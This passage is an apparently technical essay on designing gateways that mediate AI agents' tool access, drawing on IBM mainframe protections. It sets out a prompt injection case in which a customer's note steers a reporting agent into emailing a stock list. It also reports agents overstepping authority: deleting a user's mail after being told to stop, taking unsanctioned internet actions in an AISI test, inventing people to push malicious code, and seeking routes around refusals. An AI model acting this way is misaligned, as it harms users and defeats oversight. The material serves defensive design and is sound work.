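# Controlling AI agents' access to shared tools and data: what mainframe access methods suggest

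## How access methods and agent tool layers work

An access method is the part of a mainframe's system software that stores and retrieves records for other programs. For example, a payroll program on an IBM mainframe requests an employee's record by number, and the access method finds the record on disk and delivers a copy. When the program returns a changed copy, the access method stores it in the right place. IBM calls the file that holds the records a *data set*, and many programs may work on one data set at the same time.

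Programs that use language models are starting to share files in much the same way. An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and calls tools, such as a database query or an email service, to carry it out. When several agents read and write one store, software has to find records for them, put their updates in order and keep each agent within its authority. Such software is called a *mediating layer*. Callers' reads and writes must pass through it, and it can refuse, order or record them. Access methods have done at least part of that job for decades, so they are a natural place to look for a design. It is less clear how much of the job they do alone and how much depends on the hardware, the operating system and correct behaviour by the calling program.

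### From open to close

IBM supplies several access methods because records can be arranged in several ways. IBM's *What are access methods?* covers the common ones. QSAM (queued sequential access method) handles records in the order they arrived and reads ahead, so the next record is usually in memory before the program requests it. BSAM (basic sequential access method) is also sequential but leaves the program to group records into blocks. VSAM (virtual storage access method) can go straight to a record by its key, record number or byte position, so it suits a stock file in which many programs look up one part at a time.

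A VSAM program first builds two small tables in its own memory. The access method control block (ACB) describes the data set the program will use. The request parameter list (RPL) describes a single request, including which key to look for and where to put the record. The program then issues OPEN, which IBM describes as "Connect program and data". The system also decides at this point whether the program may use the data set. At points such as OPEN, the operating system sends its security product a query that Fagen (2015), in *z/OS System Integrity*, words as "Can User X, running Program Y, access Resource Z?"

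Next the program issues GET with a key. VSAM looks up the key in an index to find the *control interval* that holds the record. A control interval is a continuous stretch of disk space that contains records and control information about them, and VSAM always moves it as a unit. According to IBM, VSAM reads the whole interval into a buffer in memory, then moves the requested record to the program's work area. Some intervals hold hundreds of records, according to Broadcom's *Buffering Basics*, so a request for one record can bring a few hundred others into memory.

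To change the record, the program edits its copy and issues PUT. VSAM inserts the new version into the control interval and writes the interval back to disk. CLOSE ends the connection. After an update, two programs that have read the same interval may hold different copies of it. Keeping the copies consistent requires another mechanism, such as record-level sharing, a VSAM mode in which a separate server locks individual records.

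### Address spaces, keys and states

z/OS, IBM's principal mainframe operating system, gives every user and every separately running program an *address space*. IBM's *z/OS concepts* (2010) defines this as the range of virtual addresses that the operating system assigns to that user or program. Address 5000 in one space and address 5000 in another lead to different places in physical memory. A program therefore has no address by which to reach another program's private data. The exception is a common area, which appears in every address space.

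An application's address space still contains system code and data, which a second mechanism protects. Each 4-kilobyte block of memory has a *storage protection key*, a number from 0 to 15, and the running program has a key too. The hardware compares the two on every reference. Under the rules Fagen sets out, a program may read and write a block if the program's key is 0 or matches the block's. Otherwise it may not write, and may read only if the block's fetch-protection bit is off. According to IBM's *Storage protection*, the supervisor uses key 0, data management (including the routines that open and close data sets) uses key 5, and nearly all ordinary programs use keys 8 and 9. The keys separate applications from the system, but since ordinary programs have the same keys, address spaces are still needed to separate one application from another.

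The third mechanism is a single bit that puts the processor in either *supervisor state* or *problem state*. Operating system code runs in supervisor state and can use every instruction. User programs run in problem state, where the hardware rejects the instructions that control the machine. To request a system service, a user program must use special instructions that switch the state and, in the same step, jump to an address the system fixed in advance, so the program can choose the service but not where it enters the system's code. IBM has backed these barriers with a public integrity commitment since 1973.

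Much of VSAM is on the caller's side of the protection boundary rather than the system's. The caller creates the ACB and the RPL. According to IBM's *Processing VSAM Data Sets* (2014), VSAM record management, the code that carries out GET and PUT, also runs in the caller's protection key.

Under the key rules, the program can therefore change any memory that VSAM can change while running under key 8, including the tables that describe the request. VSAM also has to read the buffer to copy a record out of it, so the program can read the whole buffer, including neighbouring records. This does not give the program access to data sets it had no authority to open or to other programs' private memory. But within a data set the program has opened, GET returns one record at a time for convenience, and nothing in the hardware confines the program to that record.

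### Agents, tool calls and gateways

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs ordinary software around the model. That software gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. The software runs the operation, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

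The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common format for exchanges between agents and tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, according to Willison (2026) in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*. Two of its lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), report in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of component. A *host* is the application that holds the conversation with the model and enforces security policy. A *server* offers tools. The host creates *clients*, each of which handles the traffic with exactly one server.

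The client typically begins by requesting a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. Once the model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which returns a result, often as text, for the model to use. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own interpretation of the situation. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

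MCP has no counterpart to OPEN and CLOSE. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so every request is self-contained and any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to keep state between calls returns a *handle*, an identifier such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call. On the mainframe, by contrast, the system checks authority when the program issues OPEN, and the program's later requests rely on the result.

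A *gateway* is a mediating layer that runs as a separate service between agents and tool servers. The new revision makes gateways easier to build because requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without unpacking the message. The name alone does not identify, for example, which record an update tool will change. A tool's author can mark a particular argument to be copied into a header too; otherwise the gateway has to read the message body to find it.

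The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but a server that does none of these things can still exchange well-formed messages. MCP is therefore not a mediating layer, and someone has to build the enforcement and put it where calls cannot avoid it.

### Three agents and a stock file

An invented stock file will serve as the example throughout. It holds one record for each part that a warehouse keeps. The record for part P-100 shows a quantity of 40 and has room for a free-text note. Three agents share the file:

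- The ordering agent takes parts out of stock to fill customers' orders.
- The returns agent puts back the parts that customers return.
- The reporting agent reads the file and emails a summary to the warehouse manager.

They work through three tools. `read_record` fetches the record for a part, `update_record` replaces it, and `send_email` sends a message to any address.

If the agents were conventional programs, the obvious danger would be a collision. Suppose the ordering program and the returns program both read 40. One writes 35, the other writes 43, and the later write erases the earlier change. Agents can collide in the same way, so the mainframe's remedies are directly relevant.

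Agents also bring a danger that conventional programs do not. Suppose a customer types into the returns form an instruction to email the full stock list to an outside address. The returns agent copies it into the note on P-100. That night the reporting agent reads the record, and its model acts on the instruction. This is *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in data that an agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. A conventional reporting program would have printed the sentence under the heading "Notes", because it keeps its instructions separate from its data. A language model receives both as one stream of text, and no storage key marks which words came from the manager and which from the customer.

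### The reference monitor

The standard description of what a mediating layer must be comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force. The Air Force needed to let people with different security clearances share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might attack it from within. The study proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the stock-file example, the returns agent's row would have "read" and "update" in the stock file's column, and the reporting agent's row would have only "read".

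Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

1. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the caller can alter protects nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

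The requirements can conflict, and the study's example was a Honeywell operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system worked on users' behalf with that confinement switched off, which violated the second requirement. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism meets the second requirement but violates the third, because the system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

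On its own, VSAM's record management fails the first requirement, because it works from tables that its caller can overwrite. The parts of the mainframe around it are better candidates, namely the address spaces, the keys, the two processor states and the check at OPEN. Anderson attributes gaps of this kind to an assumption by the designers of commercial systems that the environment was benign, which led them to build controls to contain accidents and errors. Such controls can work well for years without anyone learning whether they would withstand a caller that tries to defeat them.

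Even a perfect reference monitor would have allowed the theft of the stock list, because the reporting agent had permission to read the file and send email, and it did both under its own name. The monitor compares a request with the caller's permissions and has no information about who caused the agent to make it.

Some guarantees of a mainframe access method depend on how its callers behave, while others hold whatever the callers do. A guarantee holds regardless of the callers only if no sequence of actions open to them can break it. For example, an ordinary program cannot write into another's private memory, as long as the system's own code is sound. The guarantee that VSAM acts on an accurate description of the request does depend on the caller, since it fails as soon as the program damages its own tables.

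The same test applies to rules for agents. If a gateway refuses every `update_record` call from the reporting agent, and the agent has no other route to the file, that rule holds no matter what the agent has read. An instruction in the agent's prompt to email only the manager holds only as long as the model follows it. Mainframe installations could accept many rules of this weaker kind because a tested program keeps behaving as it did in testing. An agent's next call depends on what it has just read, which in a shared file may be something a customer wrote.

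## Decide what kinds of misuse the layer must withstand

A layer that only has to catch accidental mistakes can be much simpler than one that has to stop callers who try to bypass it. IBM's mainframe software of the 1960s protected mainly against mistakes. Within about ten years, customers also wanted protection against deliberate attacks, and IBM had to rework its operating system to provide it.

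### From accidental errors to system integrity

OS/MVT was one of the most common large operating systems in the US government in the mid-1970s. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin et al., 1976) describes its design philosophy as "accidental-error". The system was meant to protect itself and its users from common mistakes, but it made no explicit attempt to stop users from deliberately interfering with it.

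The hardware could block both unauthorised reading and writing, but OS/MVT blocked only writing. Any user could therefore read everything in main memory. An accidental read damages nothing, so a designer worried about accidents has little reason to prevent it. Any user could also change entries in the central index of files. The system's activity log had no more protection than other files, so a user who had tampered with the system could also alter the record of it.

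In 1964 a committee of SHARE, the association of IBM's users, raised concerns about the security of data on machines that ran several programs at once. The committee had looked for work on the problem inside and outside IBM and reported that "very little seems to be being done".

Williams and Schrager (2012) recall in *The Beginning of Data Security* that by the early 1970s students at the University of Illinois had deleted and altered the research data of graduate students and faculty. Barry Schrager, who worked in the university's computer centre, became manager of SHARE's new security project in 1972.

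IBM responded with OS/VS2 Release 2, an ancestor of z/OS. In the release's planning guide, which Schrager quoted in a 1974 paper, IBM said it had removed all known integrity exposures. IBM also promised to accept a fault report as valid whenever an unauthorised program got past the protections through a system interface, "defined or undefined", so the promise covered even requests that no manual described.

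IBM first issued its integrity statement in 1973 and has kept it up since. Under the definition in a later version, for z/OS, a system has integrity if no program can do any of the following without authorisation from a mechanism that the installation controls:

- get round or switch off store or fetch protection, the storage-key checks on writing and reading memory
- reach a resource that RACF, IBM's security product, protects (the 1974 wording had password checking here, because RACF did not yet exist)
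- gain control in an authorised state, which means supervisor state, a storage key below 8, or authorisation through the Authorized Program Facility, by which an installation gives chosen programs system privileges

The commitment excludes programs that the installation has authorised, so they can do everything on the list without breaching it. IBM originally promised to resolve any reported integrity problem, but the later version limits fixes to releases that IBM still supports.

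The definition also doesn't cover the misuse of permissions that a caller properly holds. Schrager's paper likewise said that misused privileges or a faulty application could corrupt a database without violating data security as his project defined it. He also worried about people who combined permitted services to do something forbidden. His remedy was detailed logging, so that someone could later work out what had happened. The theft of the stock list also combined permitted services, so an operating system that fully met IBM's definition would still have allowed the message to be sent.

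The form of the statement is still worth copying. The designers of a mediating layer can name the callers, list the outcomes that no sequence of calls may produce, and treat any counterexample as a fault. For the stock file, the list might include the reporting agent changing a quantity.

### Three kinds of caller

An agent may simply make a mistake. The ordering agent might write 4 instead of 40, or repeat an update because the reply to the first one came late. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a real case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it started deleting emails and continued after she told it from her phone to stop. Her instruction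 to wait for approval was probably lost when the software condensed a large volume of mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent later replied that it remembered the instruction, which doesn't fit well with that explanation, but a model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence.

Checks for likely mistakes will catch many errors, because errors are not aimed at the layer's weak points. For example, the layer can limit how much a quantity may change in one call and keep the old record so that someone can restore it. It can also hold deletions until a person approves them, which would have saved Yue's mail regardless of what the model had lost.

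Text an agent has read may also steer it, as when the customer's note leads the reporting agent to email the stock list. The resulting call is well formed and within the agent's permissions, so a check for slips won't catch it. The layer must either track where the contents of a call came from or restrict what an agent can do once it has read text from outsiders. Whoever grants the permissions has to consider what the most ill-intentioned customer could do with them.

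Finally, an agent may pursue a forbidden result. Suppose the ordering agent has instructions to fill every order by evening. There are 40 of part P-100 in stock, customers want 60, and the layer refuses to let the quantity fall below zero. An agent that had miscounted would stop there, but one intent on filling the orders might look for another way to raise the recorded quantity, such as getting the returns agent to record parts that nobody has sent back. To withstand such an agent, the layer must enforce its rules across every sequence of calls, including calls by several agents together, and must prevent any agent from altering the rules or the log.

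Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen agents behave like this in a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

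AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI found no real-world harm as a result, and it cannot yet say to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

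### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by misusing one of its own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and sent him a coding test that contained malware.

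On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers, and the thefts began.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the case was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. He attributed the remaining steps to familiar methods and weaknesses, including reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and said that "none of it required a model".

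The case shows that attackers can also steer a caller from an employee's machine. A layer that watched only for suspicious text in records could have missed them. Limits on which systems the AI tool could reach would have applied whoever was giving it orders. As Segal's list shows, though, a layer around agents leaves the other routes open.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Several groups measured this in 2026. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. Each task has a list of actions that the user has not authorised but that remain technically possible in the test environment. The team ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

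Agents took a listed action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, reasoning effort and framework. The overall rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

The tasks are based on cases in which agents had already gone wrong, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday office work. It also omits any unauthorised action that was not on a task's list. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authorisation.

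Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. But in 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, the first question came after the first unauthorised action. If an action needs a person's approval, the layer therefore has to require it beforehand rather than let the agent decide when to ask.

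*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measures how often coding agents do more than a harmless request calls for, such as deleting unrelated files. Its benchmark has 500 scenarios, and the researchers made about 7,500 runs with four products and six models, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). In the matched scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed that statement. Stating the limits is clearly worthwhile, but it stops protecting against overstepping if the statement drops out of the prompt, as apparently happened with Yue's inbox.

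*SNARE* (2026) gives a rate of 19.51% for harmless coding tasks, from an audit of 10,000 runs. The close match with Zhang and colleagues' figure is probably a coincidence, because SNARE generates scenarios to elicit the behaviour.

Users' reports come closer to ordinary use. In 7.5% of the failures collected in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), the agent acted outside its task; in 4.2%, it took a consequential step without asking; and in 1.3%, it bypassed or disabled a security control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) identifies 44 of 695 cases in which authority granted for one purpose spread to other activities. Both sets of figures are shares of known failures, so they don't measure how often these failures occur per task.

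Developers have disclosed incidents too. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit. Such incidents show what can happen, but their frequency can't be estimated without a count of uneventful runs.

### Agents, programs and hostile programmers

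Agents share traits with both kinds of caller that designers of mainframe protection considered: the ordinary program and, after 1973, the hostile person writing a program.

| | Ordinary program | Hostile human programmer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, run again | Normally does the same thing | May do something different | May do something different |
| After a refusal | Stops, or follows a branch its author wrote | Tries another approach | May try another approach |
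| Error messages | Matches a code against a fixed list | Reads them for clues | Takes them in as text, which can shape the next call |
| Speed | Fast, along a fixed path | Slow, but can automate a repetitive attack | Fast, with a fresh choice at each step |
| Number | Many identical copies | Usually few people | Many copies, which can share what they find |

Much of the agent's column already applied to the hostile programmer. Abbott and colleagues, for instance, describe a login flaw that let a user automate password guessing without the operators noticing. A layer designed for hostile people therefore already has to deal with persistence, attention to error messages and even machine speed.

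The adaptable caller is now the installation's own software. A hostile programmer needed a motive and a way in, whereas an agent already has an account, and a stranger's text may be enough to redirect it. Agents also combine a person's flexibility with a program's speed, and many can run at once. In the AISI test, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. SHARE's project wanted the system to trace each action to an individual, who could then answer for it. A log can still identify an agent, but the threat of losing a job can't deter it as it would a person.

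Variation between runs makes testing less reliable, but less so than if failures were spread at random. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in each of their 24 configurations. In 24.3% of the 720 pairings of task and configuration, the agent overstepped at least once. If each run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%, so the failures must cluster in particular pairings, which repeated tests can find. Agents finished the task within bounds in 75.7% of single runs but did so all three times in only 63.6% of pairings, so one clean run is much weaker evidence about an agent than about a payroll program.

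### Whether protection against error is enough

If most agent failures are plain mistakes, a layer built for error might be enough, and it would be easier to build and less annoying to use. Some evidence supports this. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). In the users' reports, too, agents bypassed security controls much less often than they merely went beyond the task.

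But OS/MVT did not guard against most of these mistakes. Its hardware checks caught programs that wrote to the wrong part of memory or issued an invalid instruction, errors a machine can recognise from the request alone. An agent that deletes mail it was only supposed to list is making a valid request from a valid account. Even a layer meant only to stop honest mistakes therefore needs rules for what this agent may do in this task, which the accidental-error approach did not provide.

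Frequency is also a poor guide to loss. A rate of 17.6% is high if the attacker can choose the target and try again, and a customer can submit the returns form as often as they like.

An installation also cannot reliably sort its agents in advance into those that make mistakes and those that pursue forbidden results. The agents in the AISI test were trying to complete their assigned task, and an operator's mistake in the prompt made some of them more likely to break the rules. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on whether a model tests its boundaries. The test conditions were unusual, so the incident is not evidence that such behaviour is common, but it undermines the assumption that an agent given an honest task will do nothing worse than make mistakes.

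How much misuse a rule should withstand depends on the harm a failure would do. If an agent enters a wrong quantity for P-100, the warehouse can count the shelf and correct the record, so range checks and a saved copy may be enough, even though a determined agent might sometimes defeat them. But nobody can recall a stock list once it has gone to a competitor. The rule on where the reporting agent may send email therefore has to hold against all three kinds of caller, which is possible only if the agent can send email only through the layer.

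## Place the layer where callers cannot go round it

Where the layer runs and what lies beneath it determine whether the reporting agent can send email without going through it. IBM has run VSAM in two places, and each leaves callers different ways around it.

### In the caller's address space or in a server

Ordinary VSAM runs in the address space of the program that calls it. Programs in separate address spaces that update the same data set therefore each have their own buffers and tables, which must be kept consistent. An installation decides how much of this work VSAM does by choosing *share options* when it defines the data set. IBM's *Cross-Region Share Options* lists four. Option 1 allows either any number of readers or a single writer. Option 2 allows one writer alongside the readers. Options 3 and 4 allow any number of writers and leave it to the programs to take turns, using the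 system requests ENQ and DEQ to claim and release a named resource.

A program that leaves out the ENQ can still write to a shared data set, and IBM warns that this can cause lost records and "uncorrectable data set failures". A program with permission to update a shared data set can therefore ruin it for everyone else. The warning applies to data sets the program is allowed to open, so it doesn't show that the program can reach any others.

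Damage can come from an installation's setup or from IBM's own code, as well as from callers. IBM's *II08859*, a support notice from the mid-1990s on broken VSAM data sets, lists the most common user error as sharing a data set between systems that do not pass VSAM's lock requests to one another, which is a mistake in setup rather than in an application. The notice also lists fixes to more than two dozen IBM modules that were known to break data sets. Moving those modules elsewhere would not have fixed their faults.

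Record-level sharing (RLS) moves the work into a server. IBM's *Accessing Data Sets Using DFSMStvs and VSAM Record-Level Sharing* describes this server, SMSVSAM, which runs in a system address space and starts with the operating system. It has a separate area of virtual storage for RLS control blocks and one buffer pool for the whole system. Programs still issue GET and PUT, and VSAM passes each request to the server.

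Diagnostic printouts give some idea of how far the server is insulated from its callers. One in *DFSMS:Advanced RLS Diagnostics and Recovery* (Bohling, 2014) shows two request tables for a single PUT, the user's and one in the server's storage. This suggests that the server works from its own copy, which the caller cannot alter partway through the request. Another printout lists the buffer pools under key 50, presumably the hexadecimal form of key 5. An ordinary program in key 8 cannot write to that storage.

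A program that corrupts its own memory therefore leaves the shared buffers intact. The server also locks the records, so the program doesn't need to issue its own ENQ, which it might omit. The program can still PUT a quantity of 4 instead of 40, because the server cannot check which is right.

### The path beneath the access method

A mainframe program can bypass the access method by writing its own *channel program*, a list of commands that the disk hardware carries out, and submitting it with a request called EXCP (execute channel program). IBM's *z/OS DFSMSdfp Advanced Services* (2014) recommends using an access method instead, but any program may issue EXCP, even one running without privileges (in problem state with a user key). A rule that exists only in the access method's code has no effect on a program that bypasses it.

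The system limits what a program can do with EXCP. The program must first open the data set, and OPEN checks its authority. When the program then submits its commands, the system inserts a command before them that specifies to the disk which tracks they may access and whether they may write. According to IBM's *DASD Channel Program Prefix CCW Commands* (2014), a program may supply its own version of this command, but the system copies it and replaces the first address, the last address and the permissions byte. If the program opened the data set for input, its write commands fail.

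The system takes the track limits from the data extent block, a table it builds at OPEN that the program may examine but not modify, according to IBM's *Data Extent Block (DEB) Fields* (2014). A program can ask the disk to skip some other checks to save time, but IBM notes that the track limits are still enforced.

VSAM data sets have stricter protection. To open part of one for EXCP, a program must be authorised or in supervisor state, and must have either the data set's master password or RACF "alter" authority over it. IBM provides this route for repairs that normal VSAM processing cannot make. An installation's own tools can also weaken the protection. IBM's *Control program extensions* gives the example of a local utility that scans a whole disk and might bypass the track checks, and recommends restricting such tools to authorised programs.

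The security boundary between data sets is therefore the check at OPEN, the track limits, and the storage protection that keeps programs from altering either. The access method is not part of it. This boundary works on whole data sets because access to the disk is limited by track, not by part number.

Only software that can identify individual records can enforce a rule about them, and the rule holds only if the level below accepts requests only from that software. Likewise, a gateway for agents can protect the record for P-100 only if the database behind it refuses every connection except the gateway's.

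### Ways round record-level sharing

Even with EXCP closed off, a program can reach an RLS data set through ordinary VSAM. IBM's *Using VSAM record-level sharing* explains that the access mode depends on how a program opens a data set, not on the data set itself. The EXPORT, IMPORT, PRINT and REPRO commands of IDCAMS, IBM's standard utility for copying and listing data sets, ignore a request for RLS and open the data set without it.

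VSAM limits the harm this can do. IBM's *Share options* (2014) states that no program can open a data set for non-RLS output while another has it open for RLS. Share option 2 lets non-RLS programs read the data set during that time, but VSAM does not guarantee that they get current data. The other three options bar non-RLS programs entirely while RLS is in use. So during the working day, someone who runs PRINT on the stock file may get stale quantities, but nobody can use REPRO to overwrite live records with old ones.

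Those restrictions apply only while a program has the data set open for RLS, unless a failure interrupts an update. In that case, RLS keeps its locks on the affected records until recovery is complete. Non-RLS programs do not check those locks, so VSAM blocks them from updating the data set until then. An installation that cannot wait can lift the ban with the command SHCDS PERMITNONRLSUPDATE.

VSAM records that someone used the command and notifies CICS, IBM's transaction-processing system, when CICS next opens the data set. But according to IBM's *Supporting non-RLS access while retained locks exist* (2014), CICS then cannot determine whether it is safe to undo the unfinished changes. The installation has to supply a routine that decides.

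Stores that agents share have similar ways to bypass the gateway, such as a bulk export command, a backup job or an administrator's console that was there before the gateway. IBM refuses outside writers while the layer is in use and notifies the layer of every override, and both choices carry over well. However, somebody has to decide to run REPRO on a mainframe, whereas an agent with command-line access may find the export command by itself, and it has a reason to look for one after the gateway refuses its request.

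### Four places to check an agent

The simplest place for a check is inside the agent's own program, just before it runs a tool. A check there can use everything the program has, including the user's task, the conversation so far and the full arguments of the call. It does not cover what the tool does once it starts. An agent that can run commands or edit files on the same machine can also tamper with the check, much as a VSAM program can overwrite its own request tables. Fixed rules at this point add almost no overhead, but they can block a lot of useful work.

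A gateway keeps the check outside the agent's program. The MCP Gateway that Red Hat described in December 2025 puts many tool servers behind one address. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway returns only those the agent's user may call. It also checks every call against the user's permissions, because an agent could guess the name of a hidden tool and call it.

In Red Hat's example these permissions name whole tools, so the ordering agent either has `update_record` or does not. A gateway cannot inspect what a tool server does after accepting a call, or anything the agent does without going through the gateway. It also requires running an extra service and maintaining an identity provider and signing keys.

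*System-call mediation* works one level down, between the tools and the operating system. A program has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, so checking those calls covers every tool on the machine, including any whose description is false. But the calls reveal little about what a program is doing. Sending an email and updating a database can both appear as an encrypted connection to an IP address. Programs also make so many calls that judging each one carefully is slow.

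A monitor at the input-output boundary checks traffic as it leaves the machine, for instance in a proxy that all outgoing connections must pass through. If it decrypts web requests, it can read their destination and contents, but this also exposes any passwords they contain to the proxy. For other protocols, it may be able to read only the destination's name. It cannot stop a tool from deleting a local file.

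Which placement matters most depends on where the tools run. The warehouse's three tools act on remote services, so a system-call check on the agent's machine would reveal little about an update to P-100, while the gateway receives the part number and the new quantity. But if the agents can also run commands, a boundary monitor must close the other routes to the database and the mail server. This monitor can be as crude as the track limits on a disk, because it only has to reject connections to anything but the gateway.

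### What AgentBouncer stopped

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) combines system-call mediation with a boundary proxy and compares the result with checks in other places. The system protects the machine on which a software engineering agent works. The Linux kernel holds each relevant system call until AgentBouncer allows or denies it. AgentBouncer allows outside connections only to a proxy, which decrypts web requests and submits them for the same decision.

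AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a match in a prepared list of 60 harmless kinds of access, and then for an earlier approval that covers a whole folder or site. If none applies, a language model judges whether the operation is necessary and whether it is safe, based on the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the operation itself. It denies anything unsafe, and the less necessary an operation looks, the more certain its safety must be for the model to allow it. A denied operation fails with an ordinary permission error, so the tool can often continue without it.

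The test set paired 85 malicious goals, such as stealing a file or deleting system data, with real programming tasks. Each goal reached the agent in four ways: an instruction planted in the task, a tool with a hidden function, a malicious script already on the machine, and a code repository whose tests set off the attack. That made 340 attacks. Joos and Pradel ran them against AgentBouncer and several other defences:

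- AgentSpec compares each tool call with fixed rules.
- LlamaGuard-Tool has a safety classifier judge each call.
- Drift checks each call against a plan made from the user's task.
- AgentSentinel watches events on the machine and kills the process responsible if a model judges one unsafe.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved, no attack | Harmless tool calls broken, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
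| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

The test included only 85 tasks without an attack, so gaps of a few points in the middle column mean little. The larger differences come from where each defence sits. Drift stopped none of the attacks hidden in tools, scripts or repositories, because the tool calls that triggered them looked normal. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped most attacks by refusing most calls of any kind. AgentSentinel could observe the harmful operations but reacted after they had happened, and 24 attacks took full effect even though it killed the process. A mediating layer therefore has to hold each request while it decides.

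AgentBouncer increased the average task time from 60 seconds to 108 and model fees by 38%, or about a third of a cent per task. The fees rose so little because the model decided only about 8 of the 28,167 requests in a typical task. When Joos and Pradel used only the prepared list and denied every other request, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks. A fixed list may work better for the warehouse, whose agents do the same few jobs every day.

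Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that did not look harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Five others added malicious code to a start-up file; in those cases, the deciding model was given the name of the file but not the text being written to it. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded twice as often as the rest (14.1% against 7.1%), although mostly with actions that were not clearly harmful. The deciding model also reads the task, so someone who can steer the agent may also be able to steer the check.

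The interception comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that every reference go through the monitor, but the language model does not meet the requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse. The model's 10.6% failure rate was measured on a fixed set of attacks, so it could be higher against someone who studied the model and kept trying. For the rule on outgoing email, a short list of permitted addresses is safer than any model's judgement.

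### Who should hold the credentials

If the reporting agent has the database password, the agent, or anyone who gets the password from it, can connect directly to the database and bypass the gateway's rules. For example, text in a record could lead the agent to email the password to a stranger. The layer should therefore hold the credentials for the underlying tools, and the agent should have only a credential for the layer. Anyone who steals the agent's credential can do only what the gateway's rules allow the agent to do, and the installation can cancel that credential without changing the database password.

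AgentBouncer instead accepts that the agent's machine may contain passwords and keys the agent can read, and tries to stop them from leaving. In one set of attacks, the model usually let a tool read a security configuration file but blocked every attempt to send it out. That worked, but a single wrong decision could leak a password, which could not happen if the agent never had it.

Tool servers also need protection from each other. An agent often signs in with one access token that is valid for every server its user may reach. If the gateway passed this token on, a malicious server could use it to impersonate the agent elsewhere. Red Hat's gateway has the identity provider exchange the token for a new one that names a single server and is valid only there. Some servers accept only a fixed key. For those, the gateway fetches the user's key from Vault, HashiCorp's secrets store, and adds it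 to the request, so neither the user nor the agent handles it.

### If someone breaks into the gateway

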